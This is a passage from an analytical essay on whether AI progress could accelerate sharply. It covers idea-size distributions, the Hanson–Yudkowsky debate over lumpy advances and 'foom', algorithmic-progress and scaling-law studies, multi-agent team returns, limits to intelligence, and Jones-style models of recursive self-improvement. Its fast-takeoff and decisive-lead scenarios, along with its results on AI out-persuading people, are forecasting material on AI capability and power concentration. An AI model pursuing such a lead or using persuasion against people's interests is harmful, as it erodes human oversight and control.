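One objection to the recipe model is that nobody can test a billion recipes, let alone the 10^30 or so that a hundred ingredients allow. The economist Martin Weitzman, whose earlier model also treated ideas as combinations, concluded that our ability to process ideas limits growth and that the number of combinations hardly matters. Jones replies that researchers can dismiss most combinations at a glance. When another economist presented similar calculations at a seminar, George Akerlof reportedly asked whether most of the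 combinations weren't like chicken ice cream. Chess grandmasters also find good moves without examining each of the vast number of possibilities.

If that reply is wrong and researchers had to test recipes one at a time, exponential growth in the number of researchers would produce only exponential growth in the number of draws. With a thin tail, progress would then be linear at best. Jones also assumes that the qualities of different recipes are independent, although two recipes that share most of their ingredients would probably be about equally good. He thinks the result would still hold if this similarity in quality fell quickly enough as recipes became less closely related, but he leaves the question to later work.

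For AI progress, more attempts are enough if idea sizes have a Pareto tail. If the tail is thin, researchers also need a growing stock of things to combine and a way to ignore nearly all the bad combinations. The outcome when AI systems make the attempts themselves depends on a feedback loop that this simple model leaves out.

### Evidence from patents

With a Pareto tail, the percentage gain from each new record-setting idea doesn't shrink over time, so a constant number of records per year can sustain constant growth. Records drawn from a thin tail bring smaller and smaller percentage gains, so the number per year must grow exponentially to keep growth constant.

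Kortum pointed out that American inventors received about 40,000 patents a year in 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fits the Pareto model. Later patent counts fit it much less well. In 2019 the US patent office granted 390,000 patents, including 186,000 to American inventors. Jones notes that under Kortum's model, the rise in patents would imply an eightfold increase in economic growth, which didn't happen.

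Patent counts from 1950 and 2019 may not be directly comparable, however, because the law changed and companies had more reason to file. Jones also looked at breakthrough patents, whose text differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. Their number rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, although it was fairly stable between 1950 and 1980 and then rose sharply. Patenting was growing in most fields even before the legal changes of the 1980s and later. Between 1950 and 1990 it increased in 121 of 129 technology classes, and the exceptions were mostly declining industries such as leather and railways.

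This evidence only moderately favours thin tails and combinatorial search. Breakthrough patents did not grow at the steady rate that the simplest version of Jones's model implies, and economic growth did not rise and fall with them. All these counts also describe technology in general, and the distribution of ideas in AI could have a heavier tail. The most direct way to find out is to look at the sizes of individual AI advances.

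### The dispute over lumpiness

AI developers usually combine good ideas rather than keep only the best one. A new training method can work alongside an older improvement to the network's design, so the gains accumulate. The tail index, k, then determines how much of the total gain comes from a few advances. Under the 80/20 rule, the top 0.8% of ideas would supply about half of the total, but with k = 2 they would supply only about 9%. Progress can therefore be much more uneven under one heavy-tailed distribution than under another.

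The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky have disagreed about lumpiness since a debate on Hanson's blog in 2008. Hanson expects rapid change once AI can replace most human workers, but he expects it to spread across many teams around the world. He thinks the main reason anyone might expect a single team to leap far ahead is that it could find an unusually large advance, according to a passage reproduced in Issa Rice's wiki entry *Lumpiness*. He considers this unlikely because most of the value of innovation, in computer science as elsewhere, has come from many small improvements. He accepts some exceptions, including nuclear weapons and the origin of humans.

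A heavier tail makes large leads more likely. Suppose one team has the best idea and another has the second-best. Under the Pareto distribution with k = 2, the best idea is on average twice as large as the second-best, no matter how long the search lasts. Under the exponential distribution, the average gap is 1, which is about 15% of the second-best idea's size after a thousand draws and about 7% after a million. Jones makes the same comparison for companies, whose profit margins depend on how much better their technique is than their closest competitor's.

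In October 2017 Google DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a version of AlphaGo that learned Go from the rules and games against itself, without studying human games. It reached superhuman strength in three days. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky counted this as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson over "foom", slang for a very fast takeoff. The system became stronger after its developers discarded everything people had learned about Go. It was also simpler than its predecessor, whereas Hanson's view implies that a powerful system should need many components developed by different companies.

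Yudkowsky particularly emphasised the speed of the gain. His earlier argument for a fast takeoff had relied on AI systems improving their own design, but AlphaGo Zero had improved enormously without doing that. He thought that if other laboratories couldn't quickly copy it, the reason was either Google's specialised chips or DeepMind's unusual expertise, and either would allow one laboratory to pull ahead.

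Hanson answered that one large event should barely change our estimate of a distribution. We learn little from a single huge earthquake about how common they are, because we already expected one occasionally. He said two large AI advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

How well Hanson's answer works depends on how the example was chosen. Suppose huge advances make up either 1% or 5% of all notable advances in AI, and both possibilities are equally likely. If we pick one advance at random and it turns out to be huge, 5% becomes five times as likely as 1%. But if we know only that at least one of the last hundred advances was huge, 5% becomes only about 1.6 times as likely, because that would probably have happened either way. People discussed AlphaGo Zero because it was remarkable, so it is closer to the second case, and Hanson's answer is mostly right. If the next two advances were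 both huge, the odds would be 25 to 1 in favor of 5%, and it would be reasonable to change our minds.

The three days cover only the training run, and DeepMind's researchers had already spent years developing AlphaGo. Go is also a narrow task with fixed rules, where a program can play millions of practice games and the winner is always clear. Hanson argued that a broad and powerful system might still need much more complexity. Yudkowsky complained that this left too little that could change Hanson's mind before it was too late. He later said that progress since the debate had gone even further in his direction than he had expected, because simple designs with more computing power had produced surprisingly general systems.

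Hanson suggested in 2018 that if advances in machine learning were unusually lumpy, a few papers should collect an unusually large share of the citations. In most fields, citation counts follow nearly the same curve once divided by the field's average, and he expected machine learning to be similar. He also noticed a weakness in this test, which is that citations may depend on a paper's rank within its field. The best paper of the year could then attract the same share of citations whether it was slightly better than the next one or a hundred times better.

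The test also does not settle whether ordinary lumpiness would be enough for one team to leap ahead. Citation counts are already very uneven in every field. Rice raises this point in the entry and adds that people rarely say how uneven a distribution must be to count as lumpy.

### Small insights and sudden jumps

Capability can jump even if every insight is small. *Lumpiness* describes a case in which researchers need many small improvements, and most make little visible difference until one supplies the last missing part. The first atomic bomb is an example. Researchers made hundreds of separate advances in physics and engineering before they had a nuclear bomb that could explode at all, and the first one tested had the force of around 20,000 tons of TNT.

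A long task can have a similar threshold. Suppose a system has to get all 100 steps of a job right. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes the job about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step it completes the job 37% of the time, and at 99.9%, 90% of the time. The improvement from 90% to 99% would look small to a developer who measured single steps, even though it made a useless system useful to a customer who needed the whole job done.

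Hanson's evidence about citations and small innovations concerns the size of the insights, so it doesn't rule out this kind of jump, but it does bear on whether the jump would give one team a lasting lead. If the many small insights are public, rival teams will be close to the same threshold and should cross it soon after. A team that kept the last few insights secret would have a better chance of staying ahead, but only until others found them too.

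Large jumps in technological progress seem to happen occasionally. In a survey completed in 2020, AI Impacts examined 37 trends, such as the speed of messages across the Atlantic and the power of explosives. It calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate each new record represented. Ten events clearly represented more than a century of progress at once on at least one measure, including the first transatlantic telegraph cable, the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic, and the first nuclear weapons.

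The survey doesn't show how often technologies jump in general, because AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends where jumps seemed likely. Including more technologies that improved gradually, such as computers and mobile phones, would lower the proportion that jumped. Some of the jumps also had little to do with ideas. Records for the size of ships and buildings often changed abruptly because somebody paid for something enormous, built with existing methods. An AI company could cause a similar jump by spending far more than its competitors on a training run.

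Whether an event counts as a jump also depends on the measure. Nuclear reactions release roughly a million times as much energy per kilogram as chemical explosives, but the first nuclear weapons were so expensive that their explosive power per dollar was comparable to that of ordinary bombs. A jump in what is possible can come well before it has much practical effect. The first lasers had little use, and the first nonstop flight across the Atlantic barely succeeded. Nuclear weapons were unusual in being useful from the start, partly because their materials were so scarce that the builders could hardly make a series of crude prototypes.

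### How a few changes drove algorithmic progress

Research on language models gives more direct evidence about idea sizes in AI. Earlier work estimated that better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the changes responsible.

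The researchers measured each change by its *compute-equivalent gain*. If a new method reaches the same performance with a third of the computing power, the gain is 3. They first took a small modern language model and altered one component at a time, such as its activation function or the procedure for adjusting its parameters. Most individual gains were below 2. Multiplying the separate gains for all the changes they studied, including the change of architecture, gave 21.7. The combined changes produced a gain of only 7.9 because some of them partly solved the same problems.

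Small gains like these couldn't explain a factor of 22,000, so Gundlach and colleagues tested whether some advances become more valuable in larger training runs. They trained a range of small models using the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and the LSTM (long short-term memory network), a leading earlier design that processes text one piece at a time. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computing power to reach a modest level of performance, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level.

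They found a second change of this kind in how developers divide computing power between a larger model and more training text. An influential 2020 rule, named after its lead author Jared Kaplan, put too much of that power into model size. The "Chinchilla" rule of 2022 corrected this by increasing model size and training text in equal proportion. The mistake made little difference in small training runs but more in large ones.

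Extrapolated to the computing power of notable models in 2023, the gains were as follows. The last column uses logarithms because the gains multiply.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain | Share of the total, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| From the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes together | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | about 3,360 | 100% |

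Two changes account for 88% of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could reconstruct. The other gains were uneven too, with a few close to or above 2 and most below 1.5. Progress was therefore much more concentrated than Hanson's picture of many small improvements would suggest.

The figures are uncertain, though. The largest Transformer in the experiments had about 29 million parameters, which is tiny by 2023 standards. The factor of 352 comes from extending the trend to far larger training runs, so a small error in the slope would change it considerably. The total is also 6.5 times smaller than 22,000. Better data could explain the gap, as could many small innovations that the experiments didn't include. If small innovations explain the whole gap, the share of the two large changes falls from 88% to about 72%.

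Two large advances in eleven years are too few to estimate a tail index. They show that progress was lumpy over this period, but a Pareto distribution and a log-normal could both easily have produced them. The choice of period also matters, because a study covering only the years from 2018 would have missed the Transformer and found much smaller gains.

Later advances may have been large too. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, from the research organisation Forethought, gives the example of "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Gundlach and colleagues assumed that this change gave a constant gain of 2, but other studies have estimated gains of 7 and 20 at large scales. Forethought also thinks that training models to reason step by step, with rewards for correct answers, was probably the largest single advance of recent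 years. Nobody has measured that gain as carefully as the Transformer's, partly because this training may help most on tasks unlike those used in it.

These findings don't fit neatly into the model of random draws, in which an idea's size is fixed from the moment someone finds it. The Transformer's advantage was about 8 in small experiments and, by extrapolation, 352 in large training runs. Developers could therefore underestimate a major advance if they tested it only on small models, or even reject one that made small models worse. More computing power can make existing ideas more valuable and help developers find out which new ones are worth pursuing.

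This dependence on scale can also make the gains from a single large idea arrive gradually. Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017, and its advantage over the LSTM kept growing for years as developers built larger models. On a graph, that growth could look like a steady stream of new discoveries. Because the design was public, other companies could also benefit from it, and those with the most computing power benefited most. The Transformer may therefore have been the kind of large advance that Yudkowsky expected, but it gave no single team a decisive lead, which is consistent with Hanson's doubts.

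## What more compute, more copies and more intelligence buy

As developers put more computing power into training a model, its errors shrink along a smooth, fairly predictable curve called a *scaling law*. The Transformer's growing advantage in larger training runs is one instance of this pattern, which developers rely on when they plan their spending. A scaling law describes what extra spending achieves when the method stays fixed and no AI system improves another.

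### From computing power to accuracy

Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) reported scaling laws for translation, image recognition and speech in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*. The best-known figures for language models come from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), the paper behind the Kaplan rule. They measured *loss*, a penalty that is small when a model gives a high probability to the word that actually comes next. With computing power C,

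loss = constant × C^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, so the loss falls by only 11%. Halving the loss would take 2^20, or about a million, times the computing power.

Even a perfect model couldn't predict every word, because most sentences could continue in several ways. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), who proposed the Chinchilla rule in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated the lowest achievable loss at 1.69 on their scale. A model at that floor would give the right next piece of text a probability of about 18%, as a geometric average. On their fitted curve, halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 90 times the computing power. That is a large increase, but far smaller than a factor of a million, largely because the loss is measured from the floor rather than from zero.

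### Small improvements on long tasks

Customers want finished tasks, not a lower loss, and a modest gain in accuracy can make a large difference to whether a task gets finished, as it did in the 100-step job.

In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Ord (2025) modelled this for *agents*, which are AI systems that work through a task on their own with tools such as a code editor. Ord supposed that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of the task, with minutes counted in the time a skilled person would need. Its chance of success then falls like the amount left of a radioactive substance:

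chance of success = 2^(−t / h)

Here t is the length of the task and h is the agent's half-life, which is its 50% time horizon. The failure rate per minute is proportional to 1/h, so halving that rate doubles h and the length of task that the agent can complete at 80%, 99% or any other level of reliability.

The table shows what successive halvings of the failure rate do for an agent that attempts an eight-hour task.

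| Half-life of the agent | Chance of finishing an eight-hour task |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.4% |
| 2 hours | 6% |
| 4 hours | 25% |
| 8 hours | 50% |
| 16 hours | 71% |
| 32 hours | 84% |

Someone who tested agents only on eight-hour tasks would see a sudden rise and then a plateau, even though the failure rate fell steadily throughout.

The model doesn't make the halvings any cheaper, however. If halving the failure rate takes 90 times the computing power, then so does doubling the task length. Steady exponential growth in spending would give steady exponential growth in task length, with no acceleration. (The 90 is only an illustration, since a scaling law for loss doesn't directly give the failure rate of an agent.)

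The tasks an agent can complete with high reliability are also much shorter than those it can complete half the time. An agent with a half-life of 16 hours can complete tasks of about five hours 80% of the time, but only tasks of about 14 minutes 99% of the time.

Ord found that a constant failure rate fitted METR's results for AI agents quite well. People's success rate fell more slowly as tasks got longer, perhaps because people are better at noticing and repairing their mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that a model became more likely to make new errors when the record of its work so far contained errors. An agent that learned to recover from its mistakes could therefore gain more on long tasks than a constant failure rate implies, and one whose mistakes led to further mistakes could gain less.

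### From one system to a million

A company that owns one capable agent can run as many copies of it as its chips allow. Many arguments for a fast takeoff depend on this, because the first AI that could do research would soon be running as a million copies.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) doubts that a million agents would discover much more than a small team. He argues that adding agents makes a system faster but does little to help it solve harder problems. He ranks returns by how quickly they diminish. If output grows as the square root of input, doubling the output takes four times the input. With an exponent of 0.1, it takes 1,024 times the input. On a logarithmic curve, each tenfold increase in input adds the same amount of output, and on a weaker curve that amount shrinks. Naam thinks the clearest evidence on large teams of agents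 points to logarithmic returns or worse.

Models that predict an intelligence explosion assume much larger gains from extra workers. In an illustration by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. Alan Chan and colleagues assume in a 2026 paper that doubling research labour makes software improve 2.6 times as fast. Naam compares such assumptions with experimental results and finds that the measured gains are already far lower at 100 agents, and that the gap is orders of magnitude by a billion agents.

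The billion-agent figure is an extrapolation across many powers of ten from curves for much smaller teams, and Naam would like more data. He also compares different quantities, since the experiments measure how much harder a problem a bigger team can solve, while the models concern how many improvements researchers find in a year. A hundred agents might score barely higher than ten on a fixed test and still complete several times as many separate experiments. Naam's evidence is therefore strongest against the idea that adding agents alone would produce breakthroughs beyond the reach of the underlying model.

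### Why extra copies add less and less

The simplest way to use many copies is to give them all the same task and keep the best result. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested this on twelve tasks that a program could score, including faster code for graphics chips and formal mathematical proofs. They gave about 100 independent agents twelve hours each. Fifty agents achieved 81% to 100% of the improvement that a hundred did.

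This is the search for the best of n draws again, with attempts in place of ideas. If scores follow a normal distribution with average μ and standard deviation σ, then for large N

expected best of N attempts ≈ μ + σ × √(2 ln N)

The square root of a logarithm grows extremely slowly. On one task, attacking a web browser, agents completed an average of 3.75 of 16 steps, with a standard deviation of 0.75. If scores followed the normal curve that far out, the best of a thousand agents would reach about 6.1 steps and the best of a billion about 8.3, so a millionfold increase in computing power would add roughly two steps.

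The billion copies would do much better than this if their scores had a Pareto tail. But scores capped at 16 or 100 points can't have a heavy tail, so the saturation is partly due to how people score these tasks. It is also partly due to the agents, because copies of one model share its blind spots and running more of them samples only the variation between runs. Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* that deep breakthroughs are more likely to come from groups of AI agents that differ in how they think.

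Letting the copies communicate helps more than adding copies. In one of the machine-learning tasks, the best of ten separate agents scored 69.1 on average. When Wang and colleagues let ten agents post notes to a shared forum, the team averaged 79.0 for the same amount of work. But on all four tasks where they tried single large teams, a team of 100 scored lower than a team of 64. Ten separate teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8% to 30%. Large groups tend to converge on one approach, so splitting them up preserves some variety.

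Large teams can also stop working. In one experiment in *Worse Together* (2026), between 4 and 16 agents had to share a limited computing budget and decide whose jobs mattered most. Among agents built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 66% took some action in teams of four but only 10% did in teams of sixteen, apparently because no agent took responsibility for setting priorities. A leader told to rank the jobs by value helped, except in the largest teams. Wang and colleagues found that a manager made their teams worse, but their agents did not share a budget.

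### Faster work or harder problems

In Anthropic's speed tests of its model Claude Opus 5.5, the largest improvement came from moving from one agent to ten, according to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*. A hundred agents were far ahead of ten or thirty after two hours, but the smaller teams caught up given more time.

Economists describe this kind of return with an exponent, λ. If N workers make a project go N^λ times as fast as one would, λ is 1 when they never get in each other's way and lower when they do. According to Understanding AI, Ord estimates λ at between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, similar to estimates for people. At those values, a hundred agents would work between 10 and 25 times as fast as one.

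The most famous result credited to a large number of agents is OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that about 10,000 agents had solved it in an 88-hour run. With λ between 0.5 and 0.7, a single agent would need between one and six years to do the same work. This is a rough guess, because Ord's estimate is for a different model, but it shows how speed can amount to a new ability in practice, since nobody would have waited six years for the answer.

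The run used 10,000 agents, but Noam Brown, who works on multi-agent systems at OpenAI, said that 1,000 might have done nearly as well and that the company hadn't tested this because of the cost. He gave the underlying model nearly all of the credit and the multi-agent approach less than a tenth. A later batch of OpenAI results also suggests that the model matters most. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #189*, OpenAI solved 90 of the top 500 open problems in mathematics with an average of about three hours of computing per question, at the level of its Pro service.

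Experiments that compare teams directly with single agents give better evidence that teams can solve *harder* problems. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. A team that shared a directory of notes matched the success rate of a group of separate agents four times its size, and the advantage grew with team size. The team also reliably solved one task that no single agent could.

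Some of their other results beat the human record. One task was to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits with a given accuracy. The best human solution was 2,461 bytes, the best single agent's was 3,160, and a team of four agents' was 1,957. Park and colleagues caution that separate agents can do better when compute is short or when there is no clear measure of progress.

Wang and colleagues' formal-proof task supports the same conclusion. The best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0 out of 100, while the best of ten teams of ten scored 54.8. Both had twelve hours, so it is unclear whether a lone agent would have caught up with more time. On another task, though, giving agents twelve hours instead of six raised their average score only from 52.0 to 52.7. Agents on that task seem to have been stuck, and more time would not have been a substitute for another agent with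 a different idea.

How AI agents are organised can matter more than how many there are. The software company Cursor asked two versions of its agent swarm to rebuild the database program SQLite from the manual alone. The new version used separate agents for planning and for writing code. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, every configuration of the new version passed the whole test suite, while the old one got bogged down in conflicting edits. The test measured whether a hard job got done, but because it compared two ways of organising agents, it can't show what adding more of them would achieve.

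### What teams cost

Many reported advantages of agent teams shrink when a single agent receives the same budget. Samway, D'souza and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents*, found that teams beat solo agents on difficult software projects but cost three to seven times as much. In Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026), teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and the difference in score was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) reports an exact tie between the team and the single agent on a set of simulated household tasks, even when the budget was counted in the way that most favoured the team.

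Whether a team of agents outperforms a single agent depends on whether the task divides into parts. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a centrally coordinated team did 80.9% better than a single agent on financial reasoning, where agents could work on separate pieces. On tasks that required step-by-step reasoning, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* says that large gains require tasks whose parts need little shared context, but that most economically important tasks probably qualify.

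Whether several agents outperform one can also depend on how much reasoning the comparison allows. In one study that *PACE* (2026) re-examines, agents that debated each other beat a single agent by 7.7 percentage points when each side was limited to 100 tokens (short pieces of text), too few for either to finish its reasoning. From 1,000 tokens upward, the single agent was ahead by two to four points.

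Copies of a cheap model can still sometimes substitute for a better model. Wang and colleagues compared teams of a 27-billion-parameter model with GPT-5.6 Sol at equal cost. On the proof task, one GPT-5.6 Sol agent beat one team, but eight teams did slightly better than five GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which cost the same. The small model's teams won on four of the eight tasks. The stronger model's scores varied little from run to run, so repeating it gained almost nothing.

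The returns to running more copies may also improve. Developers have only recently begun to train models to cooperate, and λ could rise as they get better at it. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that forecasts of explosive growth need an estimate of how quickly technology improves our ability to use more research effort at once.

### The case for a ceiling

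More intelligence per agent would avoid coordination problems, but its value depends on how much room there is to improve on human performance. Some researchers think there is often very little.

François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, thinks clever people are not enormously far below the upper bound on intelligence. In remarks that Noah Smith quotes on his blog Noahpinion, Chollet describes intelligence as the efficiency with which a mind converts information into skill, which has a limit. He compares it to the roundness of a ball, which can't increase much once the ball is nearly round, rather than to the height of a tower, which a builder can always add to. Machines would also have faster processing and better memory, but he points out that people already get much of that from computers and notebooks.

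Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more testable claim in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think chess, where machines far surpass people, is unusual, and that in many other tasks chance limits how well anyone can do and trained people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting political events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

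One source of such limits is missing data. However intelligent a detective is, they need clues, and some facts that would settle a case may never have left a trace. The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Smith also quotes, says that a smarter reasoner fills the gaps between known facts better but doesn't produce new ones. Finding new facts requires running an experiment or waiting for events. For a related reason, *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) argues against the common inference that superintelligence in every field would arrive soon after AI research is automated.

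Chaos limits prediction even when data are plentiful. If a small error in measuring today's weather doubles every day, an instrument a thousand times as precise would extend a reliable forecast by ten days, and one a million times as precise would extend it by twenty. However intelligent the forecaster, the length of a reliable forecast grows only with the logarithm of the instrument's precision.

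These arguments apply only to patterns that people can already see. Smith suggests that some parts of the world follow patterns too complicated for a person to grasp or explain. Human language seems to be an example, since linguists have never written down all its rules, yet language models use it fluently. If markets, plasmas or cells are similar, a machine may be able to partly predict what looks like chance to a human expert.

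### Forecasting and persuasion

Forecasting shows how little room a ceiling can leave. Forecasters often use the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the probability they gave and what happened, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. If an event has a true probability p and a forecaster says q, the average score is

p × (1 − p) + (q − p)^2

For an event with a 30% chance, a forecaster who says 40% scores 0.22 on average, and one who correctly says 30% scores 0.21. Correcting the ten-point error improves the score by less than 5%, because almost all of the score comes from chance. But someone with better information might know that the event's chance was really 5% or 90%, and could then score much better than either of them.

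On ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the best forecasters in past tournaments had an adjusted Brier score of 0.081 in October 2025, against 0.101 for the best language model, where lower is better. The institute expected models to match these forecasters in late 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that AI will not get *meaningfully* ahead. The October scores don't show that they were right, because the models tested are now old, and a tie wouldn't prove them wrong. Stronger evidence would be whether the models' scores level off near those of the best people or keep improving.

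The evidence against a low ceiling is stronger in persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The canvassers were trained and knew the task well.

The finding shows that professionals were far from the limit for an ordinary kind of persuasion. It doesn't directly refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote about getting people to act against their own interests. A donation costs the donor money, but many donors are glad they gave, and talking someone into a ruinous investment could be much harder.

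It is less clear that greater intelligence was responsible. In an earlier comparison of 19 language models, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) found that special training for persuasion and better instructions increased persuasiveness more than model size did. The most persuasive systems made the most factual claims per conversation. A machine can instantly produce relevant claims on any subject, which no canvasser can do. That advantage comes from memory and speed, so persuasion might improve much less between generations of models than it did when machines replaced people.

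### Where there is room for a leap

The largest leaps should come on tasks where people are far from the best possible performance and a machine can easily check its own progress, such as mathematics, code optimisation and the search for security flaws. A proof checker rejects a wrong proof at once, so a thousand failed attempts use up only computing power, and one success is enough. More intelligence makes each attempt better, and running more copies raises the chance that one of them succeeds.

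Machines also have a lot of room to surpass people at long jobs full of small steps. People make mistakes in these jobs too, and as a machine's failure rate keeps falling, it can finish longer and longer jobs. There is also a lot of room where people are limited by attention or memory. Smith's example is refining rare earths, which depends on countless small tricks that no single employee knows. An AI system that watched every sensor in a plant could find and spread such tricks quickly without being cleverer than the engineers.

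Machines have much less room to improve on human performance where chance dominates or where each step must wait for a real-world process to finish. A machine might never be much better than a thoughtful friend at recommending restaurants. Many jobs combine such work with work that machines could do far better than people. If a drug takes three years to design and seven to test in trials, a machine that designed it instantly would be a spectacular advance in chemistry, but patients would still wait seven years for the drug.

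## When AI research on AI can outrun diminishing returns

When an AI system does AI research, the result is a better AI system, which can then do the next round of research. Designing a drug benefits patients but has no such feedback. Each round of AI research may come faster than the one before, or the rounds may slow as the easy improvements run out.

*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) describes this as a question about the returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI system can put its work into getting more computing power, building faster computers or finding better algorithms, each of which increases the work it can do afterwards. Yudkowsky thought an intelligence explosion depended on the size of these returns, which nobody had worked out, whereas Good had written that one would "unquestionably" follow.

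Yudkowsky illustrated why the size matters with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi ran in a Chicago rackets court in December 1942. The outcome depended on how many further neutrons each neutron led to, on average. As long as the number was below 1, the reaction levelled off. Fermi had his team withdraw a control rod until the number reached 1.0006, and the neutron count then doubled every two minutes until they shut the pile down 28 minutes later. In a nuclear explosion the number might be about 2.3. AI research could also have a threshold above which progress feeds on itself rather than dying away, though Yudkowsky did not claim that AI research resembles uranium.

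In the case Yudkowsky called an "intelligence fizzle", most problems take exponentially more computing power for each further step of improvement. An AI that invests an amount of work w in itself gains only log(w). If w is 1,000, the gain is 6.908. Adding that to the original 1,000 and investing the total raises the gain only to 6.915, so reinvestment achieves almost nothing. In a milder case, which he associated with Hanson, AI joins a world economy whose discoveries have fed further discoveries for many decades but have produced only roughly exponential growth. Growth would then speed up gradually as AI took over more of the work.

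Yudkowsky argued for an intelligence explosion. He pointed out that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence did not require exponentially more selection. He admitted that this account was greatly oversimplified. It is also indirect evidence, because natural selection and engineering produce improvements in different ways. AI research has its own record of progress, and economists have a standard equation for interpreting such records.

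### Jones's equation

Jones published the equation in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. Most recent models of self-improving AI adapt it:

dA/dt = constant × R^λ × A^(1−β)

In these models, A is usually software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that a fixed amount of computing power yields, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. R is the research input at a given moment, such as the number of researchers.

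The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort, as it did for teams of agents in the previous section. It is 1 if researchers never repeat each other's work and lower if they do.

The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Its effect is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which gives the percentage growth rate:

growth rate of A = constant × R^λ / A^β

If β is 0, the same researchers can raise efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, their yearly percentage gain has halved by the time efficiency has quadrupled.

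Computer chips are the best-known example of ideas getting harder to find. Under Moore's Law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found that keeping up this pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

The number of transistors on a chip grew far more than research did, which makes the rise in research less discouraging for a feedback loop. Research increased 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Over the same forty years or so, the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, so each doubling of research went with about five doublings of transistor numbers.

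This ratio is the *returns to research*, r. In Jones's equation it equals λ/β. For A to grow at a constant percentage rate, R^λ must rise as fast as A^β, so λ times the growth rate of R must equal β times the growth rate of A. The growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R is therefore λ/β. Researchers can thus estimate r from the two growth rates without knowing λ or β separately, as Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) explain in *Estimating Idea Production*. For chips, if λ is 1, β is about 0.2, so each doubling took about 15% more research than the one before.

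### Closing the loop

Once AI can do AI research, more efficient AI software supplies extra researchers, because the same computers can run more copies. Chip companies, in contrast, had to keep hiring people, because better chips did not provide more chip designers.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a toy model to show what this changes in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). At first, a fixed stock of computers runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same computers can then run two researchers. The table compares two cases. In the fizzle, each doubling of efficiency takes three times as many papers as the last, and in the explosion it takes one and a half times as many.

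| Researchers | Fizzle: papers needed | Fizzle: months taken | Explosion: papers needed | Explosion: months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 54 | 6.75 | 6.75 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both versions. The outcome depends on whether the number of papers needed for each doubling grows faster or more slowly than the workforce, which doubles every time. In the explosive version, infinitely many doublings would take eight months in total, so efficiency would become infinite by then if nothing interfered. If the number of papers needed exactly doubled each time, every doubling would take two months and growth would be exponential. In the long run, r is about 0.63 in the fizzle and 1.7 in the explosion.

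Jones's equation gives the same threshold. If AI does all the research, research input is the available computing power C multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so R = C × A. Substituting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = constant × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

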